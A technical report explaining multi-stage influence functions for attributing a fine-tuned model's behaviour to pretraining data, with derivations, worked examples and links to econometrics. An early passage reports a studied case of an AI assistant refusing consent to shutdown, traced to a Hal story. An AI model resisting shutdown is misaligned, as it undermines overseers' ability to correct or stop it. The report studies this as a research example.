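# Multi-stage influence functions: tracing a fine-tuned model's behaviour to its pretraining data through the pretrained starting point

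## What does it mean for a pretraining example to influence a fine-tuned model?

A multi-stage influence function estimates how much one example from a model's pretraining data affects the model's behaviour after fine-tuning. It belongs to training data attribution, the branch of machine learning that traces a model's outputs to the data it was trained on.

Developers train most large neural networks in two stages. During pretraining they fit the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to a very large general dataset. For a language model the task is usually to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. During fine-tuning they continue training from the pretrained weights, $\theta_{pt}$, on a smaller dataset with a narrower purpose, such as following instructions or sorting tweets by sentiment. This produces the fine-tuned weights, $\theta_{ft}$.

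A pretraining document influences a fine-tuned model's answer if the answer would have been different had the document been absent from pretraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) examined a closely related question using a dialogue in which an AI assistant does not consent to being shut down. The paper ranked training passages by their influence on that reply in a pretrained model with 52 billion weights, and the top passage came from a story in which a computer named Hal pleads with its human crew to stay. But the assistant in the dialogue was a fine-tuned model, so whether it would have replied differently without the Hal passage depends on both pretraining and fine-tuning. The paper left analysing the two stages together to future work.

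*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists model debugging, data curation and payment to data rights holders as practical uses for knowing which pretraining examples influenced a model. The direct way to measure a document's influence is to delete it, repeat pretraining and fine-tuning, and compare the resulting model with the original. This requires a full pretraining run for every document, so nobody can rank a corpus this way. Influence functions replace the extra runs with a derivative.

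### The influence function for a single training stage

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions from robust statistics into modern machine learning. Its formula applies to a model trained once on one dataset.

Let the training examples be $z_1, \dots, z_N$, and let $\ell(z, \theta)$ be the loss on example $z$, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. Training looks for the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss

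$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(z_i, \theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ is the list of slopes of this loss, one for each weight. At a minimum every slope is zero, so $\nabla L(\theta^*) = 0$. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. The new optimum $\theta(\varepsilon)$ minimises $L(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z, \theta)$, and its slopes must vanish too:

$$\nabla L(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z, \theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

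This equation holds for every small $\varepsilon$, so one can differentiate it with respect to $\varepsilon$. By the chain rule, the first term becomes $H\,d\theta/d\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $L$, the matrix of its second derivatives. The second term yields $\nabla \ell(z, \theta^*)$ plus a piece that still carries a factor $\varepsilon$ and disappears at $\varepsilon = 0$. What remains is $H\,d\theta/d\varepsilon + \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*) = 0$, or

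$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z, \theta^*).$$

To get from the weights to an output, take a query $q$, the test example whose behaviour needs explaining, with loss $f(q, \theta)$. One more use of the chain rule gives the influence score:

$$\frac{d f(q)}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla f(q, \theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z, \theta^*).$$

A positive score means that more weight on $z$ raises the query's loss, so $z$ is harmful for that query. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/N$, which cancels its weight of $1/N$ in the average loss. The remaining sum is still divided by $N$ instead of $N-1$, but rescaling a loss does not move its minimum. Deleting $z$ is therefore predicted to change the query's loss by $-1/N$ times the score. Sindlinger and colleagues score the removal instead of the added weight, which drops the minus sign.

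If the gradients of the example and the query pull the weights in the same direction, training on the example helps the query. The Hessian corrects this for the rest of the dataset. It measures curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Where the loss curves steeply, the other examples keep any one example from shifting the weights much. The same gradient moves them much further where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang showed that the correction matters, using a simple classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, but the full formula marked many of those 7s as harmful.

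Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$ and is trained on 100 numbers with mean 3, where the loss on a number $z$ is $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$. The best weight is the mean, $\theta^* = 3$, and the Hessian is 1. If one of the numbers is a 4, its gradient is $3 - 4 = -1$, so $d\theta/d\varepsilon = +1$ and extra weight on the 4 increases $\theta$. If the query is an 8, its gradient is $3 - 8 = -5$ and the influence score of the 4 is $-5$. The formula predicts that deleting the 4 raises the query's loss by $5/100 = 0.05$. Recomputing the mean of the other 99 numbers gives a rise of about 0.0506. The results differ because the formula uses a linear approximation from $\varepsilon = 0$ to $\varepsilon = -1/100$, and the gap shrinks as the dataset grows.

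For a real network, $H^{-1}$ is hard to compute. A model with $p$ weights has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, or $10^{18}$ for a billion weights, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix by computing only the inverse-Hessian-vector product $s = H^{-1}\nabla f(q)$, the vector that satisfies $Hs = \nabla f(q)$. An iterative solver can find $s$ by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by trial vectors, and for a single example each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. Once $s$ is known for a query, scoring each training example takes one gradient and one dot product. The largest models also need a compact approximation of the curvature.

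A second difficulty, which more computing power would not solve, is that the Hessian may have no inverse, or one that turns tiny curvatures into very large scores. This can happen because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and a neural network's loss has directions in which it is flat or even curves downward. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to the Hessian and inverts $H + \lambda I$ instead. A large enough $\lambda$ gives every direction some upward curvature.

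Damping also changes what the score estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that damping is equivalent to a penalty on distance from the trained weights. A damped score thus describes a model that adjusts to the missing example while being penalised for moving away from those weights.

### Measuring the true effect

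A derivative only predicts the effect of removing $z$. Leave-one-out retraining checks the prediction by training without $z$ and subtracting the original query loss from the new one. For a ten-class digit classifier with one layer of weights, Koh and Liang did this for the 500 training images with the largest scores and found that predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small convolutional network of 2,616 weights that had not fully converged, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images, with damping of 0.01.

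In the convolutional test they resumed training from the existing weights (a warm start). This favours the formula, because a derivative taken at $\theta^*$ describes the neighbourhood of $\theta^*$, and a network retrained from fresh random weights may settle in a different minimum. Bae, Ng and colleagues found that influence scores for neural networks often match retraining from scratch poorly. They traced much of the mismatch to such differences between what the scores estimate and what retraining measures, and found that numerical error played a minor part.

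Sindlinger and colleagues give two reasons to doubt leave-one-out retraining as ground truth. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the model very little, while shuffling the data differently can change it noticeably, so the measured difference may be mostly noise. Leave-one-out retraining can also miss effects that appear only when a group of similar examples is removed together.

Researchers therefore often use the linear datamodeling score, which works with large groups of examples. To compute it, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, draw 100 random subsets of the training data, train models on each subset and record the average query loss or other output. They then predict each subset's output by adding up the attribution scores of its examples. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between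 the predicted and measured outputs, averaged over many queries. It is 1 if the method puts the subsets in the right order and near 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the measurements.

Averaging over several runs per subset removes much of the randomness but requires many training runs. Bae, Lin and colleagues used between 5 and 100 runs per subset, or between 500 and 10,000 in total for one setting. The measure also considers only the order of effects, not their size, and a good result for large random subsets does not guarantee that any single document's score is right. These checks are still important. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

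### Why one objective is not enough

The derivation above fails for a fine-tuned model at the step that introduces $\varepsilon$. Fine-tuning minimises an average loss, $L_{ft}$, over examples that do not include the pretraining document $z$, so the condition $\nabla L_{ft}(\theta_{ft}) = 0$ contains no $\varepsilon$. Differentiating this condition with respect to $\varepsilon$ gives $H_{ft}\,d\theta_{ft}/d\varepsilon = 0$, where $H_{ft}$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. If $H_{ft}$ is invertible, every pretraining document has an influence of exactly zero.

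For some models, a pretraining example has zero influence on the fine-tuned model. Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, the first machine-learning paper to pose the two-stage problem, note that a strongly convex fine-tuning loss, which has a single lowest point, leads to the same solution from any start, so pretraining has no effect on the final weights. In deep networks, the loss has many minima and training usually stops early, so the final weights depend on where fine-tuning began. The pretraining example affects the fine-tuned model only through those starting weights.

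Pooling the two datasets into one objective would put $z$ back into the formula. But it would also require the final weights to be optimal for the pooled data, as Bae, Lin and colleagues observe, and there is no reason to expect that after fine-tuning. A model often gets worse on its pretraining data as it learns the new task (catastrophic forgetting).

A cheaper shortcut keeps the single-stage formula and evaluates everything at the fine-tuned weights. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, give it as the naive approach. With the sign used here (theirs is the opposite), it reads

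$$-\nabla f(q, \theta_{ft})^\top H_{ft}^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_{pt}(z, \theta_{ft}),$$

where $\ell_{pt}$ is the pretraining loss. To compute the last factor, one has to run the pretraining document through the fine-tuned model and see how well it predicts each next token. That works if fine-tuning has kept the output layer, as it does when developers teach a language model to follow instructions. It fails if they have replaced the layer. A language model outputs one number for every token in its vocabulary, tens of thousands of them, while a sentiment classifier built on top of it may output two. Two numbers do not define a probability for the next token, so the pretraining loss has no value at $\theta_{ft}$, and a loss without a value has no gradient.

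The shortcut gives the single-stage influence of adding $z$ to the fine-tuning data, which is a different intervention from removing $z$ from pretraining. Bao and colleagues call the shortcut valid as long as the outputs match, but matching outputs only ensure that it can be computed.

The one-weight model shows that the two can give opposite results. In this example, fine-tuning starts at the pretrained weight of 3 and uses the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - 7)^2$, which is lowest at 7, but stops halfway, at 5. Deleting the 4 from the pretraining data lowers the starting weight by about 0.01 and the final weight by about 0.005. This raises the loss on the query, which is still the 8, by about 0.015, so the 4 was helpful. With the shortcut, the gradient of the 4 at a weight of 5 is $5 - 4 = +1$, the query's gradient is $5 - 8 = -3$ and the Hessian is 1, so the score is $+3$, which marks the 4 as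 harmful. The results differ because the 4 pulls a weight of 3 towards the query and a weight of 5 away from it.

The reversal occurs only if the weight has moved past the example. When fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, the pretraining gradient will often be similar before and after fine-tuning, and the shortcut may still rank documents sensibly. Even then, the shortcut uses the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, although the other pretraining examples limited how far $z$ could shift the weights.

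### The chain rule through both stages

The remedy is to follow the effect in the order in which it happened. Extra weight on $z$ shifts the pretrained weights, the shifted start leads fine-tuning to a slightly different end, and the new end changes the query's loss. If each of these steps is differentiable, their derivatives multiply:

$$\frac{d f(q, \theta_{ft})}{d\varepsilon} \;=\; \underbrace{\nabla f(q, \theta_{ft})^\top}_{\text{query gradient}} \;\underbrace{\frac{d\theta_{ft}}{d\theta_{pt}}}_{\text{initialization Jacobian}} \;\underbrace{\frac{d\theta_{pt}}{d\varepsilon}}_{\text{response to the example}}$$

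The response of the pretrained weights is the single-stage result, $-H_{pt}^{-1}\nabla \ell_{pt}(z, \theta_{pt})$, where $H_{pt}$ is the Hessian of the pretraining loss. The query gradient is computed on the fine-tuned model as usual. The initialization Jacobian connects the two. It is a matrix whose entries measure how much each fine-tuned weight would move if each pretrained weight were nudged before fine-tuning. In the one-weight model it is ½, because fine-tuning covers half the distance to its target and so preserves half of any change in the starting weight. The product is $-3 \times \tfrac12 \times 1 = -1.5$, which correctly predicts the rise of 0.015. If fine-tuning had run all the way to 7, the Jacobian would be 0, and so would the influence of every pretraining number.

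A new output layer is no longer a problem, because the pretraining gradient is computed on the pretrained model, which still has its original output layer. The calculation passes on the response of the shared parameters, the layers that fine-tuning inherits, and drops the response of the discarded output layer.

The Jacobian is hard to compute because it has about $p^2$ entries for a model with $p$ weights and depends on the entire course of fine-tuning. Assuming that fine-tuning preserves every change in the starting weights avoids this computation, because it makes the Jacobian the identity matrix. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) in effect made this assumption in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which studied two Cohere language models with 7 and 35 billion weights. They used the pretrained models to compute the curvature and the gradients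 of 5 million pretraining documents. For the query gradients they used versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, because those versions followed instructions much better. In the one-weight example, the same assumption gives $-3$ instead of $-1.5$, which has the right sign but is twice the true size. With many weights, the error can also change how documents rank, because fine-tuning can erase a change in one direction of weight space and preserve it in another. A document whose effect lay mainly in the erased directions would then rank too high.

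## How is influence computed when the pretrained layers are frozen?

A common way to reuse a pretrained network is to freeze its lower layers and replace the output layer with one trained for the new task. Chen and colleagues call this Case 1. Here the initialization Jacobian follows directly from the conditions for a minimum, whatever path the optimizer took. In their Case 2, fine-tuning also updates the pretrained layers, and the calculation needs an extra assumption.

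One of their test networks, which classifies images of handwritten digits, shows what the different groups of weights do. Two convolutional layers turn an image into a list of features, and their weights are the shared parameters $W$. During pretraining, an output layer $U$ on top of them learned to tell apart the digits 0 to 3. Chen and colleagues then discarded $U$, froze $W$ and trained a task head $\Theta$ on 5,000 images of the other six digits. In symbols, the two stages are

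$$(W^*, U^*) = \arg\min_{W,\,U} L_{pt}(W, U), \qquad \Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} L_{ft}(W^*, \Theta),$$

where $L_{pt}$ and $L_{ft}$ are the average losses on the two datasets (the paper writes $G$ and $F$).

Unlike the fine-tuning condition for a fully fine-tuned model, the condition for the head depends on the pretraining data, because it contains $W^*$ as a constant. A pretraining example that shifts $W$ changes the features, which slightly changes the best head.

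### Deriving the score from two optimality conditions

Give the pretraining example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. Pretraining now ends at $W_\varepsilon$ and $U_\varepsilon$, fine-tuning ends at $\Theta_\varepsilon$, and at each end the slopes must vanish:

$$\nabla_{(W,U)} L_{pt}(W_\varepsilon, U_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla_{(W,U)}\,\ell_{pt}(z, W_\varepsilon, U_\varepsilon) = 0,$$

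$$\nabla_{\Theta} L_{ft}(W_\varepsilon, \Theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

The pretraining condition is the familiar single-stage one. Differentiating it at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the response of all the pretrained weights, $-H_{pt}^{-1}\nabla\ell_{pt}(z)$. Fine-tuning inherits only $W$, so only that part of the vector matters:

$$\frac{dW}{d\varepsilon} = -\Big[H_{pt}^{-1}\,\nabla_{(W,U)}\,\ell_{pt}(z, W^*, U^*)\Big]_W.$$

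The method inverts the full Hessian $H_{pt}$, which covers both $W$ and $U$, and only then takes the $W$ part. Inverting only the $W$ block would treat $U$ as fixed during pretraining. In a real run both adapt at once, and an example that $U$ can fit almost by itself may barely change $W$.

In the fine-tuning condition $\varepsilon$ has no term of its own, but both arguments depend on it. The chain rule therefore gives two terms:

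$$\frac{\partial^2 L_{ft}}{\partial\Theta\,\partial W}\,\frac{dW}{d\varepsilon} + \frac{\partial^2 L_{ft}}{\partial\Theta^2}\,\frac{d\Theta}{d\varepsilon} = 0.$$

Write $C$ for the mixed second derivative $\partial^2 L_{ft}/\partial\Theta\,\partial W$ and $H_\Theta$ for the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss with respect to the head alone. Solving for the head's response gives

$$\frac{d\Theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H_\Theta^{-1}\,C\,\frac{dW}{d\varepsilon}.$$

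Theorem 1 of the paper consists of the formulas for $dW/d\varepsilon$ and $d\Theta/d\varepsilon$, with the first substituted into the second so that the two minus signs cancel.

The matrix $C$ is used to calculate how the new head responds to a change in $W$. It has one row for each head weight and one column for each shared weight, and each entry measures how fast the slope of the fine-tuning loss along that head weight changes as the shared weight changes. Before the shift, these slopes are all zero because the head is at a minimum. After a small shift $\Delta W$ they are $C\,\Delta W$, so the head must move by $-H_\Theta^{-1}C\,\Delta W$ to bring them back to zero.

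Some changes to $W$ leave the head unchanged. Suppose $W$ includes an embedding (a list of numbers) for every word in a vocabulary, and one word never occurs in the fine-tuning data. Changing that word's embedding does not affect the loss on any fine-tuning example, so the corresponding columns of $C$ are zero and the head stays the same. The model's output can still change for a query that contains the word.

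Chen and colleagues point out that none of this requires a convex loss. Both stages must, however, end where the gradient is zero, and $H_{pt}$ and $H_\Theta$ must be invertible. In the digit classifier, $H_\Theta$ is not invertible. With the usual classification loss, adding the same constant to all six outputs leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the fine-tuning loss is flat in that direction. A little damping makes the matrix invertible. It hardly affects the score, because the query's loss is flat in the same direction and its gradient has no component there for the inverse to magnify.

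### Two routes to the query

The query's loss $f(q, W, \Theta)$ depends on the shared parameters and on the head, and both have moved. Adding up the two effects gives the influence score:

$$\frac{d f(q)}{d\varepsilon} = \Big(\underbrace{\nabla_W f(q)^\top}_{\text{direct route}} \;-\; \underbrace{\nabla_\Theta f(q)^\top H_\Theta^{-1}\,C}_{\text{route through the head}}\Big)\,\frac{dW}{d\varepsilon}.$$

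On the direct route, a change in $W$ changes the query's features, which then pass into the old head. The other route is the head's readjustment to the changed features during fine-tuning. In the initialization Jacobian, the rows for the shared parameters form an identity matrix, because freezing preserves any change in $W$, and the rows for the head are $-H_\Theta^{-1}C$.

The routes can disagree, as in a model with one shared weight $w$ and one head weight $\theta$. Pretraining fits $w$ to the mean of 100 numbers, one of which is a 5. The mean is 2, so $w = 2$. Fine-tuning has a single target, $\theta w = 6$, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta w - 6)^2$, so $\theta = 3$. For the query, the model predicts $\theta(w+1) = 9$, but the correct value is 8, so the loss, half the squared error, is 0.5.

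Removing the 5 from the pretraining data corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/100$. Its gradient is $2 - 5 = -3$ and the pretraining Hessian is 1, so $dw/d\varepsilon = 3$ and the removal shifts $w$ by $-0.03$. The query's loss has a slope of 3 with respect to $w$ (the error of 1 times $\theta$), so the direct route changes the loss by $3 \times (-0.03) = -0.09$. The loss falls because the features become smaller, which lowers a prediction that was too high.

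But with a smaller $w$, the old head no longer gives $\theta w = 6$. The second derivative of the fine-tuning loss with respect to $\theta$ is $w^2 = 4$, and the mixed derivative is $2\theta w - 6 = 6$. The head therefore moves by $-\tfrac{6}{4} \times (-0.03) = +0.045$. The slope of the query's loss with respect to $\theta$ is the error times $w + 1$, which is again 3, so this shift changes the loss by $3 \times 0.045 = +0.135$.

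The total is $-0.09 + 0.135 = +0.045$. Refitting both stages exactly gives $w \approx 1.970$, $\theta \approx 3.046$, a prediction of about 9.046 and a rise in the loss of about 0.047, close to the estimate. So the 5 helped this query, although the direct route alone would make it look harmful. On a frozen network with a new head, a shortcut like Ruis and colleagues' identity Jacobian would keep only the direct route, which gives the wrong sign here.

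The routes have opposite signs in this example because the head compensates for the change in the features. If the query were $\theta w$, the quantity that fine-tuning fits, they would cancel exactly. Larger networks behave similarly. If a pretraining example only rescaled all the features by the same factor, a linear head trained without a weight penalty would rescale by the inverse factor, and no prediction would change. A pretraining example influences a query only to the extent that retraining the head does not undo the example's effect on that query.

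Chen and colleagues also compared two heads trained on the same frozen features, which came from a network pretrained to tell birds from frogs. One head was trained on that same task and the other on telling cars from deer. The average absolute influence score of a pretraining image, summed over the test images, was 0.055 for the first head and 0.025 for the second. They conclude that pretraining data matter more when the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks are similar. This is plausible, but they compared only two fine-tuning tasks.

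### The order of the computation

The score is a product of several matrices and vectors, and the amount of computation depends on where the multiplication starts. Chen and colleagues' Algorithm 1 starts from the query. The values in brackets are from the example with the 5.

1. Compute the query's gradients with respect to the head and the shared parameters, $\nabla_\Theta f$ and $\nabla_W f$. (Both are 3.)
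2. Solve for the first inverse-Hessian-vector product, $v_1 = H_\Theta^{-1}\nabla_\Theta f$. ($3/4 = 0.75$.)
3. Subtract the head's readjustment from the direct gradient, $a = \nabla_W f - C^\top v_1$. ($3 - 6 \times 0.75 = -1.5$.) Append a zero for every weight in $U$, so that the vector has the same length as the full set of pretrained weights.
4. Solve for the second product, $v_2 = H_{pt}^{-1}(a, 0)$. ($-1.5$, since the Hessian is 1 and the example has no $U$.)
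5. For each pretraining example, compute its gradient and the score $-v_2^\top\,\nabla\ell_{pt}(z)$. ($-(-1.5)\times(-3) = -4.5$.)

Multiplying $-4.5$ by $-1/100$ gives the predicted rise of 0.045 once more.

Step 3 needs only the product $C^\top v_1$, not the full matrix $C$, which would be enormous for a real network. One computes this product by taking the dot product of $v_1$ with the fine-tuning gradient $\nabla_\Theta L_{ft}$ and differentiating the result with respect to $W$, holding $v_1$ fixed. This takes about as much computation as one Hessian-vector product. The zeros at the end of the step are there because the query never uses $U$, the discarded layer. $U$ still affects the result because step 4 inverts the Hessian of $W$ and $U$ together.

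The first four steps do not involve $z$, so, as in the single-stage calculation, one runs them once per query and reuses the result, $v_2$, for the entire pretraining set. Starting from each pretraining document's gradient instead would require solving a separate linear system in the pretraining Hessian for every document. Because the score is linear in the query's gradients, one can find the pretraining examples that help or harm a whole test set by summing the gradients of all the test examples in step 1 and running the algorithm once.

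### The same result in statistics

Statisticians and econometricians knew the central part of Theorem 1 long before anyone applied it to neural networks. They call an estimate that depends on an earlier estimate a two-step estimator. A standard example is the economist James Heckman's correction for sample selection. Researchers observe wages only for people who work, who are not a random sample. They therefore fit a model of who works, use it to compute a correction term, and regress wages on that term and the workers' characteristics. The regression holds the fitted model of who works fixed, just as training a head holds $W$ fixed.

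Newey and McFadden (1994), in *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, put such procedures into a general form. The first-step estimate $\hat\gamma$ and the second-step estimate $\hat\beta$ (they write $\hat\theta$) solve

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i m(z_i, \hat\gamma) = 0, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g(z_i, \hat\beta, \hat\gamma) = 0.$$

If $m$ is the gradient of the pretraining loss and $g$ the gradient of the fine-tuning loss with respect to the head, these are the two optimality conditions from which Theorem 1 starts, except that each network stage has its own dataset. Newey and McFadden derive that the second estimate responds to the first at the rate

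$$\frac{d\beta}{d\gamma} = -G_\beta^{-1}\,G_\gamma,$$

where $G_\beta$ and $G_\gamma$ are the expected derivatives of $g$. This is the head's readjustment, $-H_\Theta^{-1}C$, in other letters.

They needed the formula for standard errors. Sampling error in the first step carries over into the second, and a confidence interval that ignores this is generally wrong unless $G_\gamma = 0$. In the wage example, $G_\gamma$ is zero if the true coefficient on the correction term is zero, in which case errors in the model of who works do not harm the wage regression.

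Zhelonkin, Genton and Ronchetti (2012), in *On the robustness of two-stage estimators*, asked a question closer to data attribution, namely how far one contaminated observation can move the final estimate. Their general influence function, translated into the notation used here, is

$$\frac{d\Theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H_\Theta^{-1}\Big(\nabla_\Theta\,\ell_{ft}(z) + C\,\frac{dW}{d\varepsilon}\Big).$$

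In econometrics the same observation often enters both stages, which is why the bracket has two terms. A pretraining document appears only in the first stage, so the term $\nabla_\Theta\ell_{ft}(z)$ drops out and the head's part of Theorem 1 remains.

Their simulation shows that a few outliers in the first-stage data can distort the second-stage estimate. It uses two-stage least squares, which first predicts an explanatory variable from another variable and then regresses the outcome on the prediction. In samples of 200 observations, they replaced about 1% with points whose explanatory variable, which enters only the first stage, was far too large. The second-stage coefficient had a true value of 1, and its estimate was off by 0.24 on average over 200 repetitions, compared with 0.004 without the outliers.

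Zhelonkin and colleagues compute influence only on the second-stage estimate, but a neural network's output on a query depends on $W$ as well as $\Theta$, so the pretraining data also affects it directly through $W$. This direct effect also has a counterpart in econometrics. Following 2013 work by Hahn and Ridder, *Automatic Locally Robust GMM with Machine-Learning-Generated Regressors* (2023) separates the first step's direct effect on the final quantity from its indirect effect through second-step estimation. *What No First Stage Can Detect* (2026) uses the same calculation to find the distribution of a test statistic built from a regression followed by two averages.

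Newey and McFadden's statistical guarantees do not carry over to deep networks. The guarantees assume that both estimates converge to their true values as the sample grows and that $G_\beta$ is invertible. Deep networks generally have many equally good settings of the weights, so there is no single true value. The formula is still a local approximation for these networks, but its accuracy has to be established by experiment.

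### Adapters on a frozen base

In language processing, Chen and colleagues applied Case 1 to a classifier on top of a frozen encoder called ELMo. Bao and colleagues object that this does not cover the way developers usually fine-tune large language models, and they turn to methods for updating all the weights. Yet one widely used technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), does keep the pretrained weights frozen. It adds small trainable matrices, called adapters, alongside them. In the notation of *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026), a layer with pretrained weights $W^0$ then computes with

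$$W^0 + s\,BA,$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale and only $B$ and $A$ are trainable. If $W^0$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, $B$ has size $d_{out} \times r$ and $A$ has size $r \times d_{in}$, with a small rank $r$. $B$ starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins exactly at the pretrained model. The adapters can be tiny. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), adapters of rank 8 for a Llama model with a billion weights had about 1.2 million weights, or 0.12% of the total.

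This is Case 1 with the adapters as $\Theta$ and the frozen base as $W$. If the model keeps its original output layer, that layer is also part of $W$, so there is no discarded $U$ and step 3 of the algorithm needs no zeros. A pretraining document can again affect the model's output on the query in two ways. It shifts the base, which changes the output directly and also leads fine-tuning to produce different adapters.

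If every layer had full-rank adapters, trained to an isolated minimum of the fine-tuning loss, they could compensate for any small shift in $W^0$. The combined weights would end up in the same place and the pretraining document would have no influence, just as with a strongly convex loss. Low-rank adapters can undo only part of a shift, so the rest stays in the combined weights and affects the model's output on the query. Adapters also add flat directions, since multiplying $B$ by an invertible $r \times r$ matrix and $A$ by its inverse leaves $BA$ unchanged. Damping handles these harmlessly, as it does the constant added to the digit classifier's outputs.

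No published paper appears to have used Theorem 1 in this way. Influence studies of LoRA models work with the adapters alone. In *DataInf*, Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023) score the fine-tuning examples of LoRA-tuned language and image models. They replace the inverse of an average of matrices with the average of their inverses, each of which has a simple closed form. They show that the bound on the resulting error grows with the number of weights in a layer, so the method suits small adapters. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* also scores fine-tuning data using the adapter weights. *Influcoder* (2026) omits the curvature and compares the directions of two adapter gradients.

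Influence scores for fine-tuning examples can correctly leave out the base weights, because fine-tuning examples cannot change frozen weights. If the same scores were computed for a pretraining document, they would estimate the effect of adding that document to the fine-tuning data. They omit the document's effect on the base weights, $dW/d\varepsilon$, and the mixed derivative $C$ between adapters and base.

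Computing the missing pieces would take far more compute than a LoRA run. Step 2 takes little compute because it involves only the adapters, and Kwon and colleagues' approximation could replace its solver. Step 3 requires derivatives with respect to all the base weights, which LoRA training avoids computing. Step 4 requires solving a linear system with the pretraining Hessian of the entire base model, and that system is as large for a LoRA model as for a fully fine-tuned one.

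## What connects the two stages when all the weights are fine-tuned?

When fine-tuning updates every weight, the pretrained weights matter only as the starting point. If the loss has a single lowest point and training reaches it, the starting point makes no difference. But a deep network's loss has many minima, and fine-tuning usually ends in one close to where it started. Chen and colleagues rely on this in their Case 2.

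Even when the fine-tuning loss has many minima, the derivative of the fine-tuned weights with respect to the pretrained weights can be zero. For example, the loss $(\theta^2 - 1)^2$ has minima at $-1$ and $1$. Gradient descent with small steps reaches 1 from both 0.5 and 0.51, and the endpoint changes only if the starting point crosses zero. Deleting one document from a large corpus changes the pretrained weights very little, so it will rarely move them across such a boundary.

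A small shift in the starting weights persists through fine-tuning only if training stops before it reaches a minimum or ends at a minimum where the loss is flat in some direction. For example, the loss $\tfrac12(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 1)^2$ is flat along the line $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$, where every point is a minimum. Gradient descent on this loss changes both weights by the same amount, so it preserves their initial difference $\theta_1 - \theta_2$. Fine-tuned networks generally meet both conditions, because developers stop training early and the loss is flat or nearly flat in many directions.

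### A penalty that exists only on paper

To get a formula, Chen and colleagues pretend that fine-tuning solved a slightly different problem. For a model that keeps all its layers, the problem is

$$\theta_{ft} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{ft}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta - \theta_{pt}\rVert^2.$$

The added proximity term grows with the squared distance from the pretrained weights, and $\alpha$, which is assumed to be much smaller than 1, sets its strength. The actual training run did not use this penalty. The term stands in for an optimizer that starts at $\theta_{pt}$ and ends somewhere nearby. Bao and colleagues use the same approach for language models.

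With $\theta_{pt}$ back in the objective, the method for frozen layers works again. At the optimum the slopes vanish:

$$\nabla L_{ft}(\theta_{ft}) + \alpha\,(\theta_{ft} - \theta_{pt}) = 0.$$

Write $J$ for the initialization Jacobian $d\theta_{ft}/d\theta_{pt}$ and differentiate this condition with respect to $\theta_{pt}$. The first term gives $H_{ft}J$, where $H_{ft}$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss without the penalty. The second gives $\alpha(J - I)$. Therefore $(H_{ft} + \alpha I)J = \alpha I$, and

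$$\frac{d\theta_{ft}}{d\theta_{pt}} = \alpha\,(H_{ft} + \alpha I)^{-1}.$$

Putting this into the chain rule for the two stages gives the complete influence score:

$$\frac{d f(q)}{d\varepsilon} = -\,\alpha\,\nabla f(q, \theta_{ft})^\top\,(H_{ft} + \alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{pt}^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_{pt}(z, \theta_{pt}).$$

The new factor, $\alpha(H_{ft} + \alpha I)^{-1}$, reduces the shift in the pretrained weights to the part that fine-tuning leaves in place.

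As with frozen layers, the computation starts from the query. One solves $(H_{ft} + \alpha I)v_1 = \nabla f(q)$ for $v_1$, then $H_{pt}v_2 = \alpha v_1$ for $v_2$, and scores each pretraining example $z$ as $-v_2^\top\nabla\ell_{pt}(z)$. For language models, Bao and colleagues approximate the curvature with EK-FAC, a compact layer-by-layer method.

We can check the formula on the one-weight model from the start of the report. Pretraining ended at 3, the fine-tuning loss was $\tfrac12(\theta - 7)^2$, fine-tuning stopped at 5, and the true Jacobian was ½. With $\alpha = 1$, the penalised loss is lowest at 5, and the formula gives $1/(1+1) = \tfrac12$. The query gradient of $-3$ then gives $v_1 = v_2 = -1.5$. The pretraining number 4 has a gradient of $-1$, so its score is $-1.5$, as before. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the penalised loss is lowest at 6.96 instead of 5, and the Jacobian is 0.0099,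 about fifty times too small.

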